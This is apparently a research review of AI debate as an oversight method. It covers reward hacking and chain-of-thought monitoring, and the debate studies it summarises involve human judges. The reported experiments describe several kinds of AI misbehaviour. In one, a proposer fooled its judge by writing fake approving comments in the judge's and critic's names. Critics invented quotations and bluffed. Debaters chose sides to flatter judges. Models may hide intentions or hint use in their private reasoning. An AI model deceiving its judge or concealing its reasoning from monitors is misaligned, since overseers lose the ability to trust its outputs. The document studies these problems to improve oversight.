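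The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. MCC could also fall because a better proposer makes subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch. That can't explain the results without a critic, where the judge's approval rose while the proposer's accuracy fell.

### A small gain at the peak and a larger one afterwards

| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy on test problems |
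|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, one critique | 74.74% |
| Checked answers | 77.30% |

The score was 72.63 with the judge alone, 74.74 with the critique and 77.30 with checked answers. The critique therefore closed 2.11 points, or about 45%, of the 4.67-point gap between the judge alone and checked answers.

That percentage is uncertain because it combines three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on checked answers. If the true peak with a critic were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 73.69%, the share recovered would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. A run that stays near its best for longer also has more chances to produce a high measurement by luck.

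Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because Kenton and colleagues needed the answer key to find each peak. A developer with no key and no critic would probably train for too long and end up with a model below the 72.63% peak. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so stopping at the wrong time would reduce it much less.

Slower training may account for some of this stability. In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A proposer that changes more slowly would take longer to learn to fool the judge. But slower training alone wouldn't explain why debate reached a higher peak.

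The researchers also matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training, to test whether the debaters had stopped improving or were just keeping pace with each other. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The results showed no clear sign of the cycling between strategies that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

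### What the proposer learned without a critic

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write parts of its solution as if it were the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. It also used authoritative language, took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

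One published example is about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile, to which the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch, knowing only that letter 8 is done. The proposer assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 next, so it counted only which of letters 1 to 7 could remain and got 2⁷ = 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it after typing some of the remaining letters. After its solution, the proposer wrote a review in the critic's name that found no flaws, although this protocol had no critic. It also wrote several approving comments in the judge's name, including "Good logic." The real judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted it.

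A trick like this works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This may explain why proposers trained on checked answers earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones, while those trained on the judge's votes showed a smaller gap. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the gap grew much more for checked answers than for the judge's votes. A model can apparently learn to fool a judge from relatively few examples and then do it on new problems.

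Two attempts to fix this without a critic failed. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, but the proposer learned to fool it even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner.

In preliminary experiments, debates with an untrained critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than having no critic, and some did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Optimising the critic added little in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, but there the proposer couldn't learn new tricks that a critic would have to keep up with.

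### What the critic learned with the standard judge

With a critic present, the proposer stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic mainly learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. The quibbles occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority.

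In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. In less than 100 words, the critic argued that no three positive numbers produce the proposer's value, because the cubic equation they would have to satisfy has only one real root. The judge checked this claim and confirmed it. It then tried at length to work out the correct minimum and failed, but still rejected the solution.

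The judge could also reject a false criticism. When a critic claimed that a correct solution about logarithms contradicted itself, the judge checked the algebra, found that the critic had misunderstood it, and accepted the solution.

### When the rebuttal helped

In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was already doing well enough after one critique.

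They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so it could no longer work through most problems itself. The differences between the setups were now clear. The judge stayed most reliable with both a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with no critic. Proposer accuracy followed the same order. A proposer trained with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and only a critique.

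The speeches were worse than one would expect from the accuracy. With the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold or capital letters. Its valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes. In the rebuttal, the proposer also used bold text and capitals, and accused the critic in return. Even so, the judge's responses dealt more with mathematical details than they had with only a critique.

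A rebuttal is well suited to answering an invented quotation, since the proposer knows what it wrote and the judge can check. This may be partly why the rebuttal helped, but the one published debate with a rebuttal doesn't show it. In that debate, the critic only asked the judge to look carefully at a calculation, without claiming that it was wrong. The proposer replied that the critic was misrepresenting its argument, and the judge accepted the solution, which was correct. The judge might well have accepted it without the rebuttal.

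The training setup also complicates the comparison. With three turns to train, only about a third of each batch went to solutions, compared with half in the two-turn debates, so the proposer had fewer chances per step to learn how to fool the judge.

Weaker judges do not always benefit from rebuttals. The smallest judge in the study by Elasky and colleagues did worse with them on mathematics. Kenton and colleagues instead used a fairly capable model and gave it no room to reason, and such a judge may still recognise a good reply.

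### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic began giving much longer speeches and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They solved this by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every word over the limit. The proposer's solution and the private reasoning had no word limit.

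The judge probably favored longer answers, which would have made length an easy way to win. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested several models on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. A score of 0 meant no preference, and 1 meant always choosing the longer or more heavily formatted answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger relative of the judge in these runs, scored 0.24 for length and 0.72 for formatting such as headings and bold text. When two people compared some of the formatted and plain answers, they chose the formatted one only 57% of the time.

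Training a model to avoid one flaw can introduce another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, and neither problem appeared without the penalty.

With the standard judge, the critic was more aggressive at 150 words than under the tighter limits. It occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Shorter speeches seem to have left less room for emphasis, although a word limit might also have pushed the critic toward bold text and exaggeration.

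The limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake in detail. A hundred words were enough to say that an equation had only one real root, but may not be enough to take a judge through a long calculation that goes wrong near the end. Kenton and colleagues see this as a serious drawback, since the judge could miss the flaws that people most need help finding. On these problems, peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. Nobody has tested whether a critic could use 500 words well if the judge were less easily swayed.

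The critic also has an advantage because it reads the solution before responding, while the proposer has to anticipate any attack when writing it. A word limit reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* credits Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but still describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

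### An honest critic with a reward for attacking

The critic's default instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to say so if the solution was correct. Another version told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct.

Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues found the same attacks and quibbles under both sets of instructions.

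The reward explains why. Suppose a solution is correct and the judge would give it all eight votes if the critic agreed. An honest critic then earns 0, while a critic that wins over a single vote by quibbling about the wording earns 1/8 = 0.125.

Kenton and colleagues don't consider a dishonest critic a failure if its attacks make the solutions better. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer when people use the model, and they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. But they admit that the shouting and empty claims they found fall short of this ideal. Like the July experimenters, they did not test whether the critic's habits spread to the answers people use.

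### Debaters told to mislead

In the opposite test, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong answer that looked right. They told it to use its private reasoning to solve the problem correctly first, then decide where to plant the error.

At first the proposer obeyed, but not very skilfully. In one published example, the task was to find the smallest whole number whose square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root, all rounded down, differ from one another and from the number itself. The proposer's method found no solution, so it gave 1,024 as its answer. The judge calculated that the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2 and rejected the answer. Sometimes the proposer wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to be wrong.

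As training continued, the proposer began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with normal instructions, both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Later, proposers without a critic began to fool the judge, as they had in the ordinary runs, so the reward could still be exploited even though training had removed the prompted dishonesty.

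Training did not correct critics in the same way when the researchers told them to make the weakened judge reach the wrong verdict. These critics kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting their claims. When a solution is correct, this instruction and the reward both favour a false accusation, so training gave the critics little incentive to stop. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

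The reward overrode an honest instruction in one role and a dishonest one in the other. But a written instruction is a mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change. Kenton and colleagues also warn that two already misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge, in which case the verdict would mean little.

### Rewarding the critic for the right verdict

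The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main runs. To test whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train critics against a fixed proposer. In one experiment, the critic earned a reward for correctly saying whether the solution was right. In the other, it earned a reward only if the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones.

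The critic learned the first task reasonably well, including on new problems, but made only slow progress on the second. So it could often tell that a solution was wrong but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge may have been too attached to its first impression, or its votes may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. The researchers did not examine these debates closely enough to say which.

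This limits how much a reward for honesty could achieve, even where answer keys exist. If the judge doesn't respond to a correct explanation, the critic has little chance to learn to give one.

### Grading the answer and ignoring the reasoning

Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions of value or taste, which may have no single correct answer. For such tasks, they suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge not used in training.

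The accuracy figures also count only final answers, so a proposer that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning scores as well as one with a sound proof. The judge followed nearly the same rule, but it could reject a solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it.

This rule makes the judge's job harder, because the judge has to work out the answer independently even after a critic has exposed a faulty step. A weak judge can't be expected to do that, and debate was meant to avoid requiring it.

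## What debaters reason in private and what they argue in public

In Google DeepMind's training runs, Kenton and colleagues rewarded hidden reasoning only for its format and the verdict it led to. But this reasoning could help anyone running a debate, because it might show that a debater expects to lose or doubts its own claim. Two studies from 2025 compared models' public arguments with other signs of what they thought. Both used questions without agreed answers, so neither could measure judge accuracy.

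### Both debaters expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held debates between ten language models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They adapted six motions from a school debating championship, such as whether governments should stop running space programmes and regulate private ones instead. Each debater argued an assigned side in an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. Both sides spoke at the same time in every round, and in the rebuttal they had to quote the claim they were answering.

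After each speech, and before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, the debater bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in a private scratchpad. It had therefore seen no opposing speeches when it made its opening bet and only two when it made its closing bet.

Exactly one side wins each debate, so accurate bets would average 50%. The table shows the results of 60 debates in each of four conditions.

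| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Both sides above 50% at the end | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 100% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 93.3% | 33.3% |

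Across all 240 debates, both sides ended above 50% in 87.5%. (The paper's text gives 61.7%, but that figure leaves out debates in which one side was above 75% and the other between 51% and 75%.)

Debaters became more confident after reading arguments against their side. This happened even when the instructions said that the opponent was an identical copy and the chance of winning was exactly 50%, although o3-mini started and ended every debate in that condition with a confidence of 50. Asking debaters to consider how the opponent could win reduced the rise to about 3 points. Telling them that the opponent was highly skilled reduced it to 6.7 points.

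The debates had no reliable verdicts to compare with the bets. Prasad and Nguyen tried a panel of six AI judges, but it was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates between different models, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. If that advantage was real, opponents of the motion had good reason to bet about 72. But supporters should then have bet about 28, so the average bet would still have been 50.

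Overconfidence matters if a protocol lets debaters decide when to concede or, as in the pilots for the 2023 human experiment, when to stop. Prasad and Nguyen cite a similar result for American college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

### A bet is not quite a probability

The betting rules gave debaters a reason to place bets that didn't match their real estimates. Each debater started with 100 tokens. The winner received the loser's bet plus an amount equal to its own bet. The published rules are unclear about whether the amount equal to the winner's bet was an extra prize or the return of its stake.

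Suppose a debater thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. If the second amount is a prize, each token it bets gains one token 60% of the time and loses one 40% of the time, so it should bet all 100 rather than 60. If the second amount is only a returned stake, its own bet can never earn it anything, so it should bet 0.

Some debaters reasoned strategically about their bets. One expected its opponent, a copy of itself, to bet high, and decided to bet the maximum for the largest payout. Another called the debate very close but bet more than 50 to show confidence. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore be strategic. But the rules stayed the same throughout each debate, so they don't easily explain why the bets kept rising.

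### Private explanations against private and public bets

Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash decide whether each bet matched its explanation, to find out whether debaters bet what they privately thought. The table compares copies of one model that bet privately with copies whose bets both sides could see.

| Bets that didn't match the private explanation | Private bets | Public bets |
|---|---|---|
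| All bets | 13.9% | 13.8% |
| Explanation contains a number | 17.6% | 20.4% |
| Explanation contains no number | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| All bets, gap of more than 10 points | 9.9% | 7.6% |

Prasad and Nguyen emphasise the 20.4% and take it as a sign that debaters adjusted their bets strategically when others could see them. The rest of the table gives little support for this, since the mismatch over all bets was the same in both conditions and large gaps were slightly rarer when the bets were public. Each condition had at most 360 bets, and only about half of the explanations contained a number, so a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

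In the four conditions, 39% to 52% of scratchpads contained a number. For the others, Gemini had to turn a phrase like "a slight edge" into an estimate, and it could see the actual bet while doing so. This probably made it more likely to find a match, which would explain why mismatches were rarer in scratchpads without numbers. Looking only at scratchpads with numbers doesn't fully solve the problem, because models that write down a probability may differ from those that don't.

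The paper describes the public condition as leaving out the statement that each side has a 50% chance, but the published instructions include it. If debaters in this condition saw the statement, they should be compared with the other debaters who saw it, and making bets public raised the average opening bet from 50.0 to 63.5. If they didn't see it, making bets public changed almost nothing.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

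In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before the debates. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to continue the project.

Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145 questions.

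To check how stable the answers were, they calculated the entropy

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of repeated answers in each of three categories: either side of the question, or a refusal to choose. The entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and about 1.10 if the three categories are equally common. Five matching answers and one different one give 0.45. GPT-4o's average was 0.0124, roughly what it would be if one answer in six differed on only four of the 145 questions.

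The answers were therefore very stable, but a model may also repeat an answer because its developers trained it to. Carro and colleagues call their measure of belief relatively weak. Because they dropped the questions that models answered inconsistently, their results also show little about questions on which models are unsure.

Before a debate, one model chose which side to defend. The researchers gave it a description of a judge who would probably disagree with its earlier answer. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

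When given a description of such a judge, the models frequently chose the judge's presumed side over their own, but they rarely abandoned their earlier answer without one. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001), though Carro and colleagues show the exact rates only in a chart. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

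Carro and colleagues see this as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. But the instructions told the debaters to convince this judge, and choosing the side a judge already favours is an obvious way to do that. Letting a debater choose its side therefore doesn't guarantee that it will argue for what it believes. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 work on open debate by asking for the model's answer without mentioning a judge.

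### Persuasive when agreeing, clearer when disagreeing

Carro and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as the actual judge and instructed it to be objective rather than play the judge described to the debaters. Each side had three turns of about 200 words. The researchers gave every debater two Elo ratings, one for arguing for its earlier answer and one for arguing against it.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their earlier answer. In sequential debates, this advantage was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and larger for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost level with o3 when both argued for what they believed, but its overall rating was much lower because it did badly when it argued for the other side.

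Carro and colleagues take this as support for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge already favored certain answers. Whichever models were debating, it chose the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of simultaneous debates and 85.9% of sequential ones on average, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. For example, one question asks whether a judge in court should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. If the debaters and the AI judge all favor refusing the bribe, whoever argues against it will usually win, however persuasive the speeches are. Carro and colleagues agree that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. Recording the judge's answers before the debates would have helped to separate the two explanations, but they did not do this.

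The same debaters wrote better speeches, by some measures, when they argued against their beliefs. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of speeches in which one model argued both sides of a question, without being told which side the model had taken earlier. It tended to rate the speech against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Speeches in line with the model's belief were slightly less aggressive.

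These results don't necessarily conflict, because the judge in the debates decided which answer was right, whereas GPT-5-chat compared how well two speeches were written. Someone defending the bribe has to find unusual circumstances and explain them carefully, while the case against it may seem too obvious to need much explanation. The defence can therefore be better written even when the judge decides against it.

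Carro and colleagues offer another explanation, though they are unsure how far it applies to AI. People find lying mentally demanding, and their lies are often longer and more elaborate, which a reader may mistake for quality. A bias toward certain positions may also have affected GPT-5-chat's ratings.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because whenever a model argued against its belief, it was also defending a different answer. A better test would compare two debaters defending the same answer when only one of them had given that answer beforehand. Whichever explanation is right, the result is a reason not to reward speeches for their apparent quality, since debaters might then get higher rewards for arguing for things they don't believe.

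### The advantage of speaking second

Carro and colleagues also compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which the second speaker always had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, two for each question, with each model opening once.

If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 debates. The researchers used a binomial test that treats every debate as a fair coin toss, under which about 163 wins would be statistically significant. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which matched the strongest debater with one of the weakest.

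The way debaters got their sides could produce the same pattern even if speaking second gave no advantage. The first speaker chose its side after reading about a judge who disagreed with it, and the second speaker got the other side. Suppose two models both reject bribes. The first speaker reads that the judge likes bribes, so it chooses to defend the bribe. The second speaker argues against the bribe and wins, because the actual judge prefers that side. If the models swap speaking order, they also swap sides, so the second speaker wins again.

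When the two models chose different sides, the repeat debate kept the sides fixed and changed only the order. Those debates alone would be a fairer test, but Carro and colleagues don't report them separately. It is still plausible that speaking last gives some advantage, since nobody can answer the final argument. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments found no significant effect, but that doesn't rule out an advantage, because judge accuracy can hide a bias towards the last speaker. If the honest side speaks last half the time, the bias raises and lowers accuracy equally often.

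### What a scratchpad is evidence of

A model's written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what actually produces the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information passing from the question to the answer through the written reasoning. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from the question straight to the answer. The paper sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning:

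- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes everything in the question that affected the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A critic's notes could meet the first condition but fail the third. For example, the notes might list three errors that fully support the critic's attack, even though the critic would have attacked without writing any notes.

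Researchers test whether a model needs its reasoning by interfering with it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual methods, such as asking for an answer without reasoning, inserting a mistake, or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model didn't need the reasoning. *Position* (2026) discusses a different approach, changing whatever the model described as decisive and seeing whether its answer changes as expected. This would suit debate well. If a critic writes in its notes that it is attacking because a step is missing, an experimenter could add the step and see whether the critic still attacks.

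The results of such tests are mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models often follow a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning, and sometimes keep reasoning long after settling on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task. The review also cites earlier signs that larger models are less faithful, whereas *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more.

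If a debater's notes are more trustworthy when it needs them to reason, they should be better evidence of some things than others. A critic tracing a long program probably has to write the steps down, so its notes are decent evidence of how it found a bug. But a critic could call a solution "incomplete" without any calculation, and without ever writing down that the solution looks correct. The absence of incriminating notes is therefore weak evidence of good faith.

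### What models leave out of their answers

Even imperfect private notes can contain things the visible text omits. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the model's private reasoning and visible answer for words related to the hint.

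| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Private reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Models mentioned the hint in their answers in about a third of these cases, and in either their answers or their reasoning in nearly nine tenths. The share of cases in which they mentioned it only in their reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models were fairly open about following a professor, but more often left out that they had used improperly obtained information.

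The method probably exaggerates the difference. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which are more likely to turn up by chance in private reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens than in a short answer. A model might also mention the professor and then work out the answer without relying on the hint.

Debaters have more reason to leave things out than Young's models, which weren't asked to persuade a judge. The instructions in both Carro and colleagues' experiment and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* forbid debaters to concede, so the scratchpad may be the only place where they can admit that the other side is right.

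Models also seem to have limited control over their private reasoning. When OpenAI tested whether reasoning models could follow instructions about what to write there, they did surprisingly badly. More post-training and longer reasoning reduced their control further, while larger models had somewhat more. OpenAI considers this good news because a model that can't easily control its reasoning may also struggle to disguise it. But following such instructions is a different task from learning, over thousands of rewarded debates, which private notes lead to wins.

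### Can rewards for the speech change the notes?

Even when the judge reads only the speeches, training reinforces private notes such as "the judge won't check this step" if they tend to come before winning speeches. The same network writes both, so a habit it learns in its speeches, such as never admitting doubt, could spread to its notes.

Young cites a warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that training on outcomes can make written reasoning less readable and less faithful. Such training rewards the final answer and does not directly reward clear reasoning. Young's example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating written examples. Its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read.

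That example shows a loss of readability, which isn't the same as concealment. Young also hypothesizes that this kind of training may explain why models mention hints in private but omit them in public. The study compared finished models, so it can't show what training changed. The evidence that rewarding only visible text makes hidden text less honest is therefore indirect, and none of it comes from debate.

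Further training can also make a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor and give that reasoning more influence over what the model does, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes. The improvement remained when the researchers removed final answers that the model had copied into its reasoning, so copying alone does not explain it. Developers could in principle train debaters this way too, though competition for the judge's votes might undo the effect.

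### Reasons to keep the notes private

Private reasoning lets a debater discard mistaken ideas before it argues in public. Arcadia Alignment's critics could not reason privately, and the judge trusted them less because of their false starts. If opponents could read each other's notes, they could quote abandoned ideas out of context. An honest critic that considered five possible errors and kept one would then look less reliable than a critic that made up a single error and wrote nothing else.

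Experimenters also use hidden reasoning to make debaters stronger than the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list it among the ways earlier experiments did this, along with using a larger model for the debaters or giving them information the judge lacked. If the judge could read all of the debaters' reasoning, the experiment would less closely resemble a judge supervising a more capable system.

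The strongest argument for keeping a critic's notes private is that letting the judge read them can train the critic to hide bad faith. Suppose a solution is correct, and the critic earns nothing for agreeing with it but earns the share of the judge's votes it wins for attacking it. If the judge can read the notes, an attack earns 0.40 when they look innocent and 0.05 when they reveal that the critic knows the solution is right. Training therefore favours disguising the notes over giving up the attack. If the notes are private, the attack earns 0.40 whatever they contain, so the critic has no such reason to disguise them.

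The blogger thezvi argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the reasoning they use to detect misbehaviour, because a model under enough pressure learns to hide its intentions there. If a judge reads the debaters' private notes and the judge's verdict sets the reward, this trains the debaters on those notes, even if the developer only wanted the notes to inform the verdict.

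### Reasons to show them

The main argument for disclosing notes is that they can reveal bad faith a judge would otherwise miss. In the invented divisibility debate, the judge would have known where to look after reading the proposer's notes.

There is some evidence from outside debate that reading a model's private reasoning helps catch cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one model read another's reasoning on programming tasks and look for attempts to cheat the tests. They found that this could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. The weaker GPT-4o could also monitor the stronger o3-mini, which is encouraging for debate, where the judge is usually the weaker model. Adding such a monitor to the reward could produce better-behaved models, as long as the training pressure was low.

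AI companies have also trained on private reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how, in some of OpenAI's training, the models that scored attempts could see reasoning they weren't supposed to grade. Anthropic has had similar accidents. OpenAI found no clear damage to its ability to monitor the trained models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Some exposure may therefore do little harm. But in a debate, the opponent would search the private reasoning for anything that could win votes, so the pressure to disguise it could be much greater.

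Who reads the notes also matters. An opponent can point out a revealing sentence that a hurried judge would miss, but can also quote the notes misleadingly. An auditor outside the debate could read them without affecting the reward. This would keep most of the benefit for detecting deception, provided the developer doesn't use the auditor's findings to penalise the model during training. If the notes have already influenced the reward, they may mislead even an auditor. One of the main concerns in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake.

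Cross-examination may expose some bad faith without anyone reading a debater's private notes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the current debate before questioning it. This can catch a debater that changes its story, but not one that tells the same lie every time.

### No direct test of disclosure

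No published experiment appears to have compared judged debates in which the debaters' reasoning was hidden with ones in which it was disclosed. Some debates, including Anthropic's in 2023, had no hidden reasoning, but leaving out the scratchpad also removes the debaters' chance to plan.

The closest comparison is Prasad and Nguyen's experiment with public bets. The bets disclosed only a number, the models weren't being trained, and no judge used the bets to reach a verdict. Regardless of what the debaters knew about their 50% chance of winning, both sides still expected to win when they could see each other's bets.

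In *AgentArk* (2026), five copies of a model read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over three rounds, and another agent then summarises the result. The copies cooperate, so none of them gains by hiding a weakness or exploiting another's. The exchange shows that models can use each other's reasoning, but it can't show what happens when they compete.

A first test would be fairly easy to run because it could reuse finished debates with hidden notes and known answers. One group of judges would read only the speeches, and another would read the notes as well. Any difference in accuracy could come from what the notes say, but the longer transcript might also distract the judges. A third group should therefore read the speeches with irrelevant text as long as the notes.

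That would measure only notes written by debaters who hadn't learned that anyone would read them. Testing the effect on training would require at least two sets of debaters, one trained with private notes and one with disclosed notes. The experimenters would then have to check whether the disclosed notes still matched what the debaters did, by using the answer key and by changing the supposed reasons for an attack. The disclosed notes might help the judge at first and become less useful as the debaters learn what not to write.

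## Human judges of debates between language models

Judges have no prior opinion about the plot of an obscure story, but they may already hold false beliefs about vaccines or nuclear fusion that a debate has to change. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, people judged debates between language models. In two of them, people became more accurate after the debate. In the third, manipulative arguments won votes for whichever side used them.

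### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptical judges, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

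Two copies of GPT-4o argued for assigned sides in three rounds: an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The judge could question either debater in each round. Debaters could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side, but the judge couldn't open them. The consultant also argued for an assigned side over three rounds. It planned each speech in private, and its instructions made winning "the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

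The table shows judge accuracy before and after 448 sessions of each protocol.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, so debate's final lead over consultancy was larger for them (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not significant). Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. However, the difference between the two groups in debate's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

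The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general beliefs apparently had little effect on their first answers. Someone who trusts masks, for example, can still be wrong about cloth ones. Debate helped people with opposing views, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it can correct errors caused by those views.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

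The comparison with consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection and the extra practice can't explain why the debate judges improved between their first and second answers, but they may have widened the ten-point gap between the protocols.

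The first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used only model judges for climate claims. The conference version reports that human judges did 4 to 10 points better with debate than with consultancy across both topics.

### Models that imitate the judges

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants and had it judge in their place. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Hiding the personas from the debaters lowered accuracy only slightly, to 77.3%.

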